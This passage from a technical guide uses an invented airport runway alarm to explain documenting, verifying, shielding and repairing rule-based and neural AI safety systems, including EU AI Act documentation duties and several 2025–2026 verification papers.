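| Origin | The ILP system Popper learned the rule from US incident reports and images of routine traffic. |
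| Support | The rule matches 61 of the accepted incident reports† and none of the accepted routine scenes. |
| Fidelity | Not applicable, because the rule doesn't describe a separate network. |
| Results on hazards | All 15 learned rules together, using facts from human annotators: 39 of 44 dangerous cases. This rule alone, using facts from the sensors: 19 of 20 staged crossings by day and 8 of 10 at night.† |
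| Exceptions | None in the rule. |
| Known false alarms | Flight B has landed and already rolled past the place where flight A is crossing.† |
| Missing facts | If the sensors lose either aircraft, this rule gives no warning. A separate alarm reports the sensor fault.† |
| Version and owner | Version 1.2, for version 3 of the detectors. The runway safety manager is responsible, and reviews the entry after any change to the detectors, definitions or runway layout.† |

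Much of the rule's meaning is in the definitions. The formula includes no distance, but the definition of `landing_runway` sets a limit of two nautical miles, which an aircraft approaching at 140 knots covers in about 50 seconds. Changing that limit to four miles could make the alarm sound almost a minute earlier, but it would also sound for more crossings that would have finished in time. The formula would stay the same, so the version number has to cover the definitions as well.

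The definitions also fix two gaps in the original rule. The rule can no longer derive a collision between an aircraft and itself, because `cross_runway` excludes an aircraft that is landing on the same runway. Using a single name for each strip prevents the rule from failing when two facts refer to opposite ends of the same strip.

The night result of eight out of ten should worry the owner, although ten crossings are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. It could be as low as about one half. Reporting only the combined result of 27 out of 30, or 90%, would hide this.

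Before anyone relies on the entry, the owner should test it with people who will use it. They could read the entry and say which of 20 new scenes should trigger the rule, and the owner could then compare their answers with the program's. The owner should count missed warnings and false warnings separately. If several people make the same mistake, the wording probably needs to change.

### Using the record in a safety case

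A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common structure with three parts: claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and arguments that connect the two.

For the airport, the main claim might be that controllers get a warning in time whenever an aircraft crosses in front of one that is landing. The argument could divide this into three smaller claims:

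1. The sensors report both the crossing and the landing.
2. The rules produce a warning from those facts.
3. The warning reaches the controllers early enough for them to act.

The staged crossings are evidence for the first claim, but weak evidence for night conditions. The formula is strong evidence for the second claim. Nothing in the entry supports the third, so the airport needs timing tests and trials with controllers. If a separate network raised the alarm, the formula would be only supporting evidence, and the airport would have to test the network directly.

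Safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants usually stay valid until the next design change. Lee and colleagues point out that this often isn't true for AI, because an outside supplier may make model updates that the system owner has no control over. If the supplier of the airport's detectors updated their model, the 27 successful detections would be evidence only about the previous version.

Programs can help keep track of such changes. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes a machine-readable safety assertion with six parts. For the staged crossings, with invented values, it might look like this:

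```
property:     Runway.LandingCrossing.Recall
description:  Warnings for aircraft crossing during a landing
metric:       Share of staged crossings that trigger a warning
value:        0.90
evidence:     hash of the rule and detector files; test log 118
context:      this airport; detectors v3; 20 day and 10 night trials
```

The hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. A program can therefore check whether somebody has replaced the detectors since the test and, if so, block the release until there are new results. It can't check whether the test was adequate. For example, a release rule that requires at least 0.85 would accept this assertion, although the system found only 0.80 of the crossings at night. If day and night had separate assertions, the rule would reject the one for night.

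Zhao also proposes formulas for combining assertions when parts become a system. In one example, a pair of models that vote together receives the lower of their two robustness scores. The same formula would be wrong for parts that work in sequence. Suppose the rules catch 88.6% of hazards when the facts are right, and the sensors supply the right facts for 95% of hazards. The formula would give 88.6%, but if the two kinds of failure never overlap, the system catches only 100 − 11.4 − 5 = 83.6%.

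Each entry covers only its own rule, so a safety case also needs a list of the hazards that the rules should address. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to generate a "risk card" that describes a proposed use of AI and gives the relevant risks from a standard list, with sources for each. The program searches for evidence for and against each risk. It reached an F1 score of 0.91 on 200 past incidents and 120 invented cases, each pairing a system with a risk that didn't apply to it.

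The program classifies a risk as "contradicting" both when the evidence is against it and when there isn't enough evidence to decide. This resembles the closed-world assumption, and it could remove a new hazard from the list because nobody has written about it. Published evidence can also be misleading. One test case involved the property company Zillow, which closed a division after its price predictions proved inaccurate. The program found papers about accurate house-price models and rejected the risk. A risk card is a useful starting point for a hazard list, but experts should check what it leaves out.

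### What the EU AI Act asks for

Under the EU AI Act, a company that supplies a high-risk AI system must prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, and a separate article requires the system to log events automatically. A symbolic record can supply part of the required information.

| The Act asks for | What the record can supply |
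|---|---|
| The system's general logic, main design choices and assumptions | Rules, plain readings and predicate definitions |
| Information about the training data, including its origin | Origin and support of learned rules; the detectors need their own account |
| Test methods, measures of accuracy and dated test reports | Results on hazards, with the reports behind them |
| Limits on performance and foreseeable unintended outcomes | Missed dangers, false alarms and the effect of missing facts |
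| Changes during the system's life | Version history |
| Automatic logs | The rule, facts and versions behind each warning |

The Act also requires material that no rule set contains, such as measures for human oversight and cybersecurity, and a plan for monitoring the system in use.

The Act does not require symbolic rules. A supplier can describe a neural network's logic in prose and support its claims with tests. Stan and colleagues argue that symbolic methods are especially well suited to meeting the Act's transparency requirements. Their argument is reasonable for a system that runs on rules. But when the rules are extracted from a network that runs separately, presenting them as the network's actual logic could make the documentation less accurate.

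The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date is for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and road traffic management. The second is for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts.

Suppliers must keep the documentation for ten years after putting a system on the market, which means until December 2037 for a system that goes on sale in December 2027. By then, whoever decided what counts as `cross_runway` may have left the company, so a written definition is useful even if everyone on the current team knows what it means.

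The airport in the example may not have to follow these articles directly. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes road traffic but not air traffic, and the Act leaves most of aviation to separate EU rules. When the EU writes aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, so the airport may eventually face similar duties.

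## Verifying the rules and the system behind them

A rule set can be fully documented and still be bad, so somebody has to check the rules themselves. Verification involves three questions that are easily confused: whether the rules are consistent and cover enough situations, whether they entail the property the airport needs, and, if a separate network makes the decisions, whether it obeys the rules. A program can often fully answer the first two, because they concern only the text of the rules. The answer to the third is usually partial or comes with an error rate.

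### Consistency and coverage

A rule set is consistent if it has at least one model. The runway rules pass this test automatically. They can conclude that a collision holds but never that one doesn't, so an assignment that makes every statement true satisfies them all. Contradictions become possible once somebody adds a restriction, for example that the alarm must stay silent for aircraft with clearance to cross:

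not (collision(X,Y) and cleared_to_cross(X))

The combined rules can still all be satisfied, for example at an airport with no traffic. But if the tower mistakenly clears flight_a to cross in front of a landing aircraft, one rule requires a warning and the other forbids it. It's therefore more useful to check whether the rules contradict each other in any situation that could occur. A solver can search for such a situation by treating the facts as unknowns.

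Coverage is harder to check because a hazard may be missing from the text. In *What We Know We Do Not Know*, Ebrahimi, Hänninen and colleagues start from safety documents that may be incomplete or contradictory. They turn the documents into a knowledge graph in which a missing fact counts as unknown, generate every feasible way of filling in the unknown facts, and check each completed version under the closed-world assumption. On a simplified seatbelt warning system, they found a 40.9% coverage gap. Many states that the specification classified as safe contained latent hazards, because sensors were confused with actuators (parts that act, such as a buzzer) in the documents and some safety properties could not be observed.

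An invented example shows how such a property gets lost. Suppose the specification treats a seat as safe when the buckle is closed. The sensor detects whether the buckle is closed, but not whether the belt is across the passenger. If `buckle_closed` and `belt_worn` are separate predicates, "the buckle is closed" has two completions, and in one of them the passenger is sitting on top of a fastened belt. The search finds this hazard only if somebody includes `belt_worn`, which may be why Ebrahimi and colleagues also ask experts for feedback. The number of completions doubles with each unknown yes-or-no fact, so a real car would be much harder to check than a simplified warning system.

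Translating rules into a formal language introduces errors. At Siemens, experts assess AI projects with a questionnaire of 33 yes-or-no attributes and 63 rules that link the answers to hazards. In *Automating AI Risk Profiling with LLM-Engineered OWL Axioms and Reasoning*, Goyal, Kamath and Sunder (2026) used a language model to translate the rules into an ontology language, then ran a reasoner, a program that derives what follows from an ontology. Every translated rule needed at least one correction. They sorted the defects into five types, four of which cannot be seen in the text.

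One of these defects classified any chatbot that met the conditions for hallucination risk as a kind of hallucination hazard instead of a system that has that hazard. This caused no contradiction. In another, a project file gave a system's output the general type "modality", but the rules required "text" or "audio", so they never applied. The reasoner correctly derived nothing, and the result looked the same as for a system without the hazard.

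According to their table, the reasoner that Goyal and colleagues used during translation detected two of the four invisible types, one with the help of a test project, although they claim that only a formal reasoner can detect all four. The mismatched type was found when a rule failed to apply, which only someone who expected it to apply would notice. Test cases with known answers are therefore as necessary as the reasoner.

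Their tests covered only 50 translated rules, not the full 63, and only two projects. The results matched the experts' assessment for all 15 listed rules. However, one project was an invented chatbot that triggers all 15, so only the other project could reveal false alarms, and only for the eight rules that it should not have triggered. The 33 yes-or-no answers allow 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, possible projects. A solver can search all of them for a particular fault, such as a fully autonomous system that processes personal data but isn't flagged for it.

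### Proof by refutation

The earlier argument that the crossing rule flags every crossing during a landing was a proof by refutation, which means assuming the opposite and reaching a contradiction. A prover, a program that searches for proofs, can do the same step by step.

The prover first rewrites the crossing rule as a list of alternatives. "C if A and B" is true exactly when A is false, B is false or C is true, which gives line 1 below. Lines 2 to 4 negate the property, with a and b standing for some pair of aircraft and r for some runway. The prover then applies resolution, which takes one line containing a statement and another containing its negation, removes the statement and its negation, and joins what is left into a new line.

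| Line | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not `landing_runway(V1,V2)`, or not `cross_runway(V0,V2)`, or `collision(V0,V1)` | The rule |
| 2 | `landing_runway(b,r)` | Negated property |
| 3 | `cross_runway(a,r)` | Negated property |
| 4 | not `collision(a,b)` | Negated property |
| 5 | not `cross_runway(V0,r)`, or `collision(V0,b)` | Lines 1 and 2, with b for V1 and r for V2 |
| 6 | `collision(a,b)` | Lines 5 and 3, with a for V0 |
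| 7 | Contradiction | Lines 6 and 4 |

The proof assumes nothing else about a, b and r, so it covers every pair of aircraft and every runway.

Here the property almost repeats the rule, so the proof was bound to succeed. A prover is more useful for properties that merely look as if the rules cover them. Wang and colleagues print two other rules with the crossing rule. With the variables renamed, they are:

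```
collision(X,Y) :- landing_runway(Y,R), same_runway(S,R), holding_on_runway(X,S).
collision(X,Y) :- on_extended_area_runway(Y,R), landing_runway(X,S), same_runway(R,S).
```

The `holding_on_runway` rule covers an aircraft that has stopped on r while another lands on r, but only if the background knowledge includes the fact `same_runway(r,r)`. Without this fact the proof fails, which is easy to miss because people take it for granted that a runway is the same as itself.

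The `on_extended_area_runway` rule puts the landing aircraft first in `collision`, while the other two rules put it second. If b is landing and a is on the extended area, the rule yields `collision(b,a)`. A program that queries only `collision(a,b)` gets no warning, unless another rule makes `collision` symmetric.

If b is taking off from r instead of landing on it, line 2 becomes `takeoff_runway(b,r)`. The prover can still combine "not `collision(a,b)`" with each of the three rules, but every attempt leaves a condition that some aircraft is landing. No fact meets this condition and no rule can derive it, so the prover runs out of steps without reaching a contradiction.

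No proof of the collision warning exists, because the three rules don't entail it. In a world where a is crossing r, b is taking off from r, and every other statement is false, all three rules are true because the conditions of each one fail, yet there is no collision warning.

This is a gap in the printed excerpt, but one of the other 12 rules in the full set of 15 may well cover it, since the vocabulary includes `takeoff_runway` and the patterns in the hand-built test scenarios include an unauthorised crossing during a take-off or landing roll. However, the full set missed five of the 44 dangerous test cases, so it may have the same gap. Anyone with the full set could check by running the same query on it.

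### Proving a property of a network

None of these proofs covers a separate network that the rules only describe, just as the proof about VIPER's Pong tree didn't cover the network it came from. To prove something about a network, a verifier has to work with its weights. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, give the usual form of the query:

∃x: P(x) ∧ Q(N(x))

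The verifier checks whether any input x in the situations described by P makes the network N produce an output that Q forbids. If it proves that no such input exists, the network obeys the property in every situation that P describes. This is again refutation, applied to the network's arithmetic instead of the rules.

To see how the search works, suppose a tiny network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its input x runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right edge. One unit outputs x when x is positive, another outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs to get the size of the steering correction, which must never exceed 1.5.

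A quick estimate considers each unit separately. Each outputs at most 1, so the sum is at most 2. This estimate is inconclusive because it ignores the fact that the two units are never active together. The verifier therefore splits the problem by the sign of x. The correction equals x if x is at least 0, and −x if x is negative. Neither can exceed 1, so the property holds.

Each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes a verifier that uses quick estimates as much as possible and exact reasoning only where they fail.

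Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report how far current tools have got. These are three of the 25 sets of problems in the competition:

| Network | Weights and other trained values | Inputs that vary | What a proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | For given ranges of the aircraft's state, the turn advice meets a stated condition |
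| Distance estimates from generated images of a vehicle | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | The estimated distance stays close to the requested one |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | Limited changes to the pixels of a given image don't change its label |

The collision-avoidance networks have 300 units each. When researchers first checked these properties, the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition allowed just under two minutes for each proof.

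The classifier is about 10,000 times larger, but a proof about it is much less like a safety rule because its input is an image. Engineers can write "the other aircraft is within two miles" as a range for one number, but nobody can write "a pedestrian is crossing" as a range of pixel values. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) at least concentrates on the confusions that matter. For one photograph of a stop sign, its method can prove that changing a chosen set of pixels by up to a fixed amount won't make the network score "60 kph" above "stop". The proof doesn't apply to any other photograph of a stop sign, or to a sign half covered in snow.

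For the vehicle networks in the table, a second network avoids this problem by generating an image of a vehicle at a requested distance. The verifier checks the two networks together, so engineers can state the property in terms of distance. The proof covers every image the second network can generate within the given ranges, but real camera images may look different.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Under the competition's strict scoring, three of the seven tools gave wrong results or failed to supply a valid counterexample, 62 times in total. A tool that relies on sampling, and so can't guarantee its positive verdicts, accounted for 55 of these. The organisers also found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not another because of rounding. When they allowed for a rounding error of one millionth, more counterexamples counted as valid and the number of bad results rose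 to 495, of which 437 came from the same tool. The winning tool had none under either method.

Ideally, an auditor would get a proof that a separate program can check. Kaulen and colleagues want the competition to require such proofs eventually. In Gokavarapu's design, every case the verifier closes comes with a certificate, a short list of numbers that a simple program can check with exact arithmetic. Gokavarapu's paper outlines experiments but reports no results, so it is unclear how large these proofs would get.

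Corsi and colleagues give the final decision to a small network and verify that network instead of a large one. A large model processes the images and instructions, then passes a list of numbers to a network with two layers of 32 units. On their indoor robot, the small network also receives 11 laser distance readings and chooses whether to turn left, turn right or move forward. The verifier checks the small network against every list the large model could send. Within the certified range of inputs, even a hallucination in the large model shouldn't make the robot drive into a wall.

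For one version of the indoor robot, the verifier certified 78.9% of the possible inputs in about 25 minutes. The verifier partly relies on sampling, and its settings allow up to 0.5% of the certified inputs to be unsafe. The 78.9% also doesn't measure how much of the time the robot receives certified inputs. In a cluttered room, the robot might spend most of its time in the other 21.1%.

The properties are also limited to what the distance sensors measure. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet handle a rule such as "don't put a glass near the edge of a table".

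### Judging plans against rules in words

People can easily state the rule about the glass in words. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *RepV*, describe a program that checks a robot's plan against rules of this kind. The plan is a short piece of code, and the check has four steps:

1. Judge: a language model reads the plan and the rule, decides whether the plan complies, and gives a reason.
2. Compress: a program turns the plan and the reason into an embedding, which a small network reduces to ten numbers.
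3. Predict: a classifier uses the ten numbers to predict whether the language model's verdict is right.
4. Correct: if the classifier predicts that the verdict is wrong, RepV reverses it.

Yang and colleagues trained the small network on 400 driving plans and 15 rules, each written in words and in temporal logic. The correct verdicts came from a model checker, a program that tests whether every possible run of a system obeys a temporal formula.

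Their use of the word "safe" is easy to misread. They call a plan safe if the language model's verdict on it matches the model checker's, so a plan to drive at a pedestrian counts as "safe" if the language model correctly reports that it breaks the rule.

RepV's verdicts were at least 95% accurate in simulated driving and on a wheeled robot doing the same tasks, and at least 90% accurate on a walking robot and a drone. Each test had 200 pairs of a plan and a rule, so up to 10 verdicts were wrong in each of the first two tests and up to 20 in each of the others. The accuracy figures don't separate bad plans that passed from good plans that failed, though only bad plans that passed put anyone in danger.

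It's also hard to say how well RepV works on rules without a formula, because Yang and colleagues needed formulas to measure its accuracy. RepV is mainly useful for those rules, since when somebody has written a formula, the model checker gives an exact answer for that formula and takes less than 0.1 seconds per plan, while RepV takes about 2.5.

The formula may also be narrower than the rule's wording. In one example, the language model classified a plan as breaking the rule "always avoid pedestrians". RepV reversed that classification, and the model checker gave the same result as RepV. But the formula requires only that the robot send no movement command in the step after it detects a pedestrian. A car that detects a pedestrian too late to stop could satisfy the formula and still hit them.

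RepV gave a 97.1% probability that the language model was wrong about this plan. It calculates such probabilities from another 400 plans whose correct verdicts are known. It first finds whether the new plan is closer to the cluster of plans the language model judged correctly or to the cluster it misjudged. It then takes all the known plans that are at least as close to that cluster's centre as the new plan is, and calculates what share of them belong to the cluster. The new plan is at the outer edge of this group, so if plans near the edge are harder to classify, the true probability is lower than the group's average. The calculation also depends on new plans coming from the same source as the 400 known ones, which isn't true of plans for a different robot.

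### Shields

A shield checks each action as the network proposes it, so nobody has to prove that the network behaves well. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common way to build one. A program computes the risk of every action in every state from a model of the environment and a safety property, and the shield blocks actions whose risk is above a threshold. The paper's test used a grid with a slippery floor next to lava, and shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. Agents with either shield had only a few accidents during training. An agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava.

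This kind of threshold limits the risk of each action, not of the whole run. If an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The computed risks are also only as accurate as the model of the environment. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program learned this model from the agent's experience. In most of the test environments, the resulting shield allowed about as many violations as one built from the true model. The estimates should be least accurate for situations that the agent rarely visits, which often include serious hazards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) extends shields based on probabilistic rules from single actions to behaviours that last several steps. This considerably reduced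 violations in the LogiCity simulator, but the method hasn't yet been tested on realistic driving.

Corsi and colleagues tested a shield on a real robot. The shield acts only on inputs that the verifier couldn't certify, where it replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. In 18 indoor runs with the shield on, the robot had no collisions. With the shield off, it collided in 27.8% of runs, which would be five out of 18. It reached its goal in 61.1% of runs either way, so the shield seems to have turned collisions into harmless failures rather than successes. With only 18 runs, the true collision rate with the shield on could still be as high as about 15%.

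In simulation, the shield removed every recorded violation, but at a price:

| Task | Success without shield | With shield | Violations without shield | With shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor, purpose-built controller | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, off-the-shelf controller | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0% | 0.74% |

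Corsi and colleagues describe the losses in success as small, which is fair for two of the tasks. But for the off-the-shelf controller, the shield removed a violation rate of 2.7% and lowered the success rate by 11.9 percentage points. Replacing about one action in 90 was enough to cause that drop, perhaps because the substitute action left the robot somewhere it couldn't easily continue from. Such a loss may be acceptable when the robot works near people, but it would tempt an operator to switch the shield off.

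### From the record to the system

Some networks are too large to verify and run without a shield. If somebody has extracted rules from such a network, the rules can still provide a limit on how often it acts unsafely. Suppose a network decides whether an aircraft may cross a runway. For each decision, define three events:

- U: the network's action is unsafe.
- D: the network takes an action that the rules don't permit, given the predicates that the detectors report.
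- M: the detectors misread at least one predicate that the rules use.

Assume that the rules never permit an unsafe action when the detectors read every predicate correctly. Now take a decision where neither D nor M occurs. The predicates are right and the rules permit the action, so the action is safe. Every unsafe action must therefore involve D, M or both:

P(U) ≤ P(D or M) ≤ P(D) + P(M)

If the disagreement rate P(D) is 0.1% and the misreading rate P(M) is 0.4%, at most 0.5% of actions are unsafe, or 5,000 in a million. The true number may be far lower, because many disagreements and misreadings do no harm. The bound is useful because a tester can measure both rates without waiting for an accident.

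The bound depends on the assumption about the rules, and the three printed runway rules don't satisfy it. They would permit an aircraft to cross in front of another that is taking off, so unsafe crossings could occur even if D and M never occurred. Using the bound therefore requires proving that the rules entail the right properties.

A limit of 0.5% could also allow unsafe actions in half of the hazardous cases. If only 10,000 of the million decisions involve a hazard, all 5,000 unsafe actions could be among them. The tester should therefore measure both rates separately on hazardous cases, as with fidelity.

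The rates are estimated from samples, so they are uncertain. By the 3/n rule, a tester needs about 3,000 independent decisions without a disagreement to support a disagreement rate of at most 0.1%, and about 750 without a misreading to support a misreading rate of at most 0.4%. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. To show that the total error rate is at most one in a million, the tester would need about three million decisions with neither kind of error.

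The bound also helps engineers decide what to work on. A shield that enforces the rules removes the disagreements but not the misreadings, because it relies on the same detectors. This lowers the bound from 5,000 to 4,000. Halving the misreadings without adding a shield would lower it to 3,000.

These figures apply only to conditions like those in the tests. In the invented airport entry, the alarm missed two of ten staged crossings at night. If misread predicates caused both misses and the true rate were 20%, the bound would allow about 200,000 unsafe actions per million such crossings, however good the daytime results were.

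## Repairing the rules and moving them to another system

The invented airport alarm missed two of ten staged crossings at night, and the right repair depends on why it missed them. With a rule set, a program can do much of the diagnosis. After a false alarm, it can print the derivation, the chain of rules and facts that led to the warning. After a missed warning, it can print the first condition in each rule that it couldn't establish. An engineer then compares the printout with what happened.

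| Fault | How to recognise it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The derivation uses a fact that was false in the scene, or a rule stops at a condition that was true | Correct the fact and find out where it came from |
| Wrong rule | Every fact in the derivation is true, but there was no danger | Add or change a condition |
| Missing rule | Every rule stops at a condition that really was false, but there was a danger | Add a rule |
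| Misnamed predicate | The same kind of wrong fact keeps appearing, because the detector doesn't match the definition | Retrain the detector or rename the predicate |

An engineer often can't tell from a single case whether a fact is wrong or a predicate is misnamed, so they should look at several. They should also print every derivation of a false alarm, since correcting one leaves the others in place.

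*PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a system that checks contracts against an organisation's policies, gives three examples of corrections that required no retraining. In the first, experts corrected the legal meaning of one predicate without changing the rule that used it. In the second, the program extracted each fact correctly but the rule combined them badly, so the experts removed some of the rule's conditions. In the third, the rule worked as written, and the reviewers recorded an exception for that one contract because changing the rule might have made it too narrow for future contracts. Recording an exception is sometimes the right choice, but a rule that repeatedly needs exceptions is probably wrong. Because these three examples were chosen for the paper, they don't show how often such small repairs are enough.

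### Two silent faults in the runway rules

Proofs about the three runway rules that Wang and colleagues print have already exposed two faults, neither of which causes an error message. The first is that the order of the aircraft matters. If flight_a is crossing runway_1 while flight_b is landing on it, a program that puts the landing aircraft first gets this:

```
collision(flight_b, flight_a)?
  crossing rule:       landing_runway(flight_a, R)           not found
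  holding rule:        landing_runway(flight_a, R)           not found
  extended-area rule:  on_extended_area_runway(flight_a, R)  not found
```

The facts are fine, because flight_a isn't landing or on the extended area. What's missing is a rule that makes the order irrelevant. The obvious choice is `collision(X,Y) :- collision(Y,X)`, which is correct as logic. But if there is no collision, a standard Prolog program can run forever, swapping the two aircraft back and forth. A new predicate avoids this:

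```
conflict(X,Y) :- collision(X,Y).
conflict(X,Y) :- collision(Y,X).
```

The alarm then has to query `conflict` instead of `collision`. If the annotators listed some pairs in an order that the learned rules don't derive, this fault could also explain some of the five dangerous cases that the full rule set missed.

For the second fault, suppose flight_c has lined up for take-off on runway_1 and is waiting there while flight_b comes in to land on it. The holding rule should give a warning:

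```
collision(flight_c, flight_b)?
  holding rule:  landing_runway(flight_b, runway_1)  found
                 same_runway(S, runway_1)            not found
```

This time the rule stops at a true condition, because nobody has stated `same_runway(runway_1, runway_1)`. The documentation for the invented airport makes this fault worse. With a single name for each strip, the only `same_runway` facts that could be true are those that relate a runway to itself. Without them, neither the holding rule nor the extended-area rule can ever give a warning. The repair is one line, plus a fact such as `runway(runway_1)` for each runway:

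```
same_runway(R,R) :- runway(R).
```

An airport that uses two names for a strip also needs to state `same_runway` in both directions. Both rules put the landing aircraft's runway second, so `same_runway(r04, r22)` covers a landing on r22 but not one on r04.

Neither repair contains a "not", so neither can cancel an existing warning, and the engineer only has to rerun the routine cases to look for new false alarms. After a repair that deletes a rule or adds a condition, the engineer should rerun the dangerous cases instead. If the rule set contains "not", the engineer should rerun both sets of cases.

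The crossing rule was learned from four scenes, two of them routine. The repaired rules still give no warning for the routine scene with parallel runways. In the other, an aircraft waits short of the runway while another lands. Pilots call this "holding short", so a detector could plausibly report it as `holding_on_runway`. If it does, the repaired rules will warn about every aircraft waiting its turn. The predicate was already misnamed, but nobody noticed because the rule that uses it didn't work before the repair.

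A repair needs to be tested on cases that its author hasn't seen. *RuleChef* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes rules for tasks such as finding case numbers in text, then writes patches for the failures. The system accepts a patch only if it also helps on cases that the model hasn't seen. Without this check, the patches drifted towards patterns that fitted only the failures the model had been shown. The check could reject good patches for rare hazards, though, because a patch can't improve the score if none of the unseen cases contains the hazard. A safety team should therefore write new cases for each repair.

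### When the rules only describe a network

If the alarm runs on the rules, both repairs take effect as soon as somebody loads the new file. If a separate network raises the alarm, the repairs don't change its behaviour, and they may make the record less accurate because the corrected rules no longer describe the faults the network still has. To change the behaviour, the team has to retrain the network or constrain it with a shield. After retraining, the team also has to extract the rules again and remeasure their fidelity.

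*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta) replaces the last layers of an image classifier with rules. Each predicate in the rules is true when a particular filter in the remaining layers is active, and each filter responds to patterns in the image. Editing a rule directly changes the classifier's verdicts but not the patterns the network detects.

Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, change what the filters detect. In one example, a rule extracted from a network identified desert roads by the sky. People specified that the network should avoid sky and buildings for this class and use ground, sand or desert instead. The method then has four steps:

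1. Represent each concept as a vector: take the filters named after it, find the ten images that activate each filter most, and average the filters' outputs.
2. Retrain the network with an added penalty, which rises when a filter's output resembles an unwanted concept and falls when it resembles a wanted one.
3. Every five passes through the data, extract the rules again and update the vectors. A filter that has stopped responding to blue sky may have started responding to clouds.
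4. After 50 passes, extract the final rules.

For each filter and image, the penalty is

0.05 × (total similarity to unwanted concepts) − 0.001 × (total similarity to wanted concepts)

so avoiding the unwanted concepts counts 50 times as much as learning the wanted ones. These are some of the results:

| Classes | Decisions that used an unwanted concept | Accuracy of the rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
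| Desert road, street | 46% → 0% | 97% → 97% | 97% → 96% |
| Desert road, highway | 46% → 36% | 86% → 86% | 91% → 77% |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 66% → 47% | 86% → 78% | 87% → 74% |
| Average of six sets | 45% → 19% | 89% → 87% | 90% → 83% |

The result is fairly good for a team that uses the extracted rules to classify images, because the rule sets shrank by about two thirds while accuracy fell by two points on average. It is less reassuring for a team that keeps using the network. The first column describes the rules' decisions, and the rules now disagree with the network on 17% of images instead of 10%, so the network may still use the sky in ways that the new rules don't capture. A more direct test would be to edit the sky out of some images and see whether the network's classifications change. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that the corrected rules may do better on images from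 other sources, which is plausible, but their test images came from the same collection as the training images.

Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, start from rules that people write, such as "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". They add probes for the concepts to a trained network, then search for small changes to an image that make the network break the rule. To guide the search, they score how well the network satisfies the rule. Suppose the network gives "red" 0.9, "octagonal" 0.8 and "stop sign" 0.3. The "and" takes the lower of the first two scores, 0.8. The "stop sign" score is lower than 0.8, so the rule is satisfied only to degree 0.3, which they try to lower towards 0. They then retrain the network on a mixture of original and altered images.

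The most relevant test used traffic-sign images with a small coloured rectangle pasted in, a different one for each class, so that networks could learn the rectangles instead of the signs. Retraining with the rules raised one network's F1 score on the original data from 0.132 to 0.939, but retraining on ordinary adversarial images, which are altered only to change the network's classification, raised it to 0.926. Across five networks, the rules added between zero and two points. Images altered to satisfy the rules better did about as well as the ordinary ones, so most of the improvement seems to come from training on altered images of any kind. The rule-based method also gave less protection against ordinary attacks, under which the same network scored 0.676, compared with 0.885 after ordinary adversarial training.

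The rules had a clearer benefit for a language model that looks for memory-safety bugs in code. Ordinary adversarial training lowered its F1 score from 0.569 to 0.423, while the rule-based version scored 0.587. The gain over 0.569 is well within the variation between runs, so the rules seem to have prevented this drop more than they improved the model.

A correction is most convenient when one rule covers many cases. In *Right for the Right Concept* (2020), a user could give a classifier a single rule to ignore the colour grey, instead of correcting images one by one. This substantially improved accuracy on one class and slightly improved it overall. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* proposes that people repeatedly query a network in logic, revise the answer and train the network on the revision. One of its queries tests whether people with the same level of risk get the same outcome.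 As in the traffic-sign work, a formula is satisfied to a degree, so training on it doesn't guarantee that the network will always obey it. *Editable XAI* (2026) argues that most methods of this kind need too much technical skill, and aims to let ordinary users edit the rules that guide a model.

This work is at an earlier stage for language models. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) switches off neurons to find those that control a behaviour, then attaches rules that predict when those neurons control it. An engineer could use the results to decide where to intervene, but the method leaves any editing to a later step.

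### What moves to another system

Suppose a second airport wants to use the first airport's rules.

| Part of the record | What the second airport has to do |
|---|---|
| Formulas and what they entail | Copy them |
| Definitions of predicates | Check that they suit local practice |
| Concept detectors | Rebuild or retrain them for the local sensors |
| Thresholds, distances and probabilities | Estimate them again |
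| Test results | Repeat the tests |

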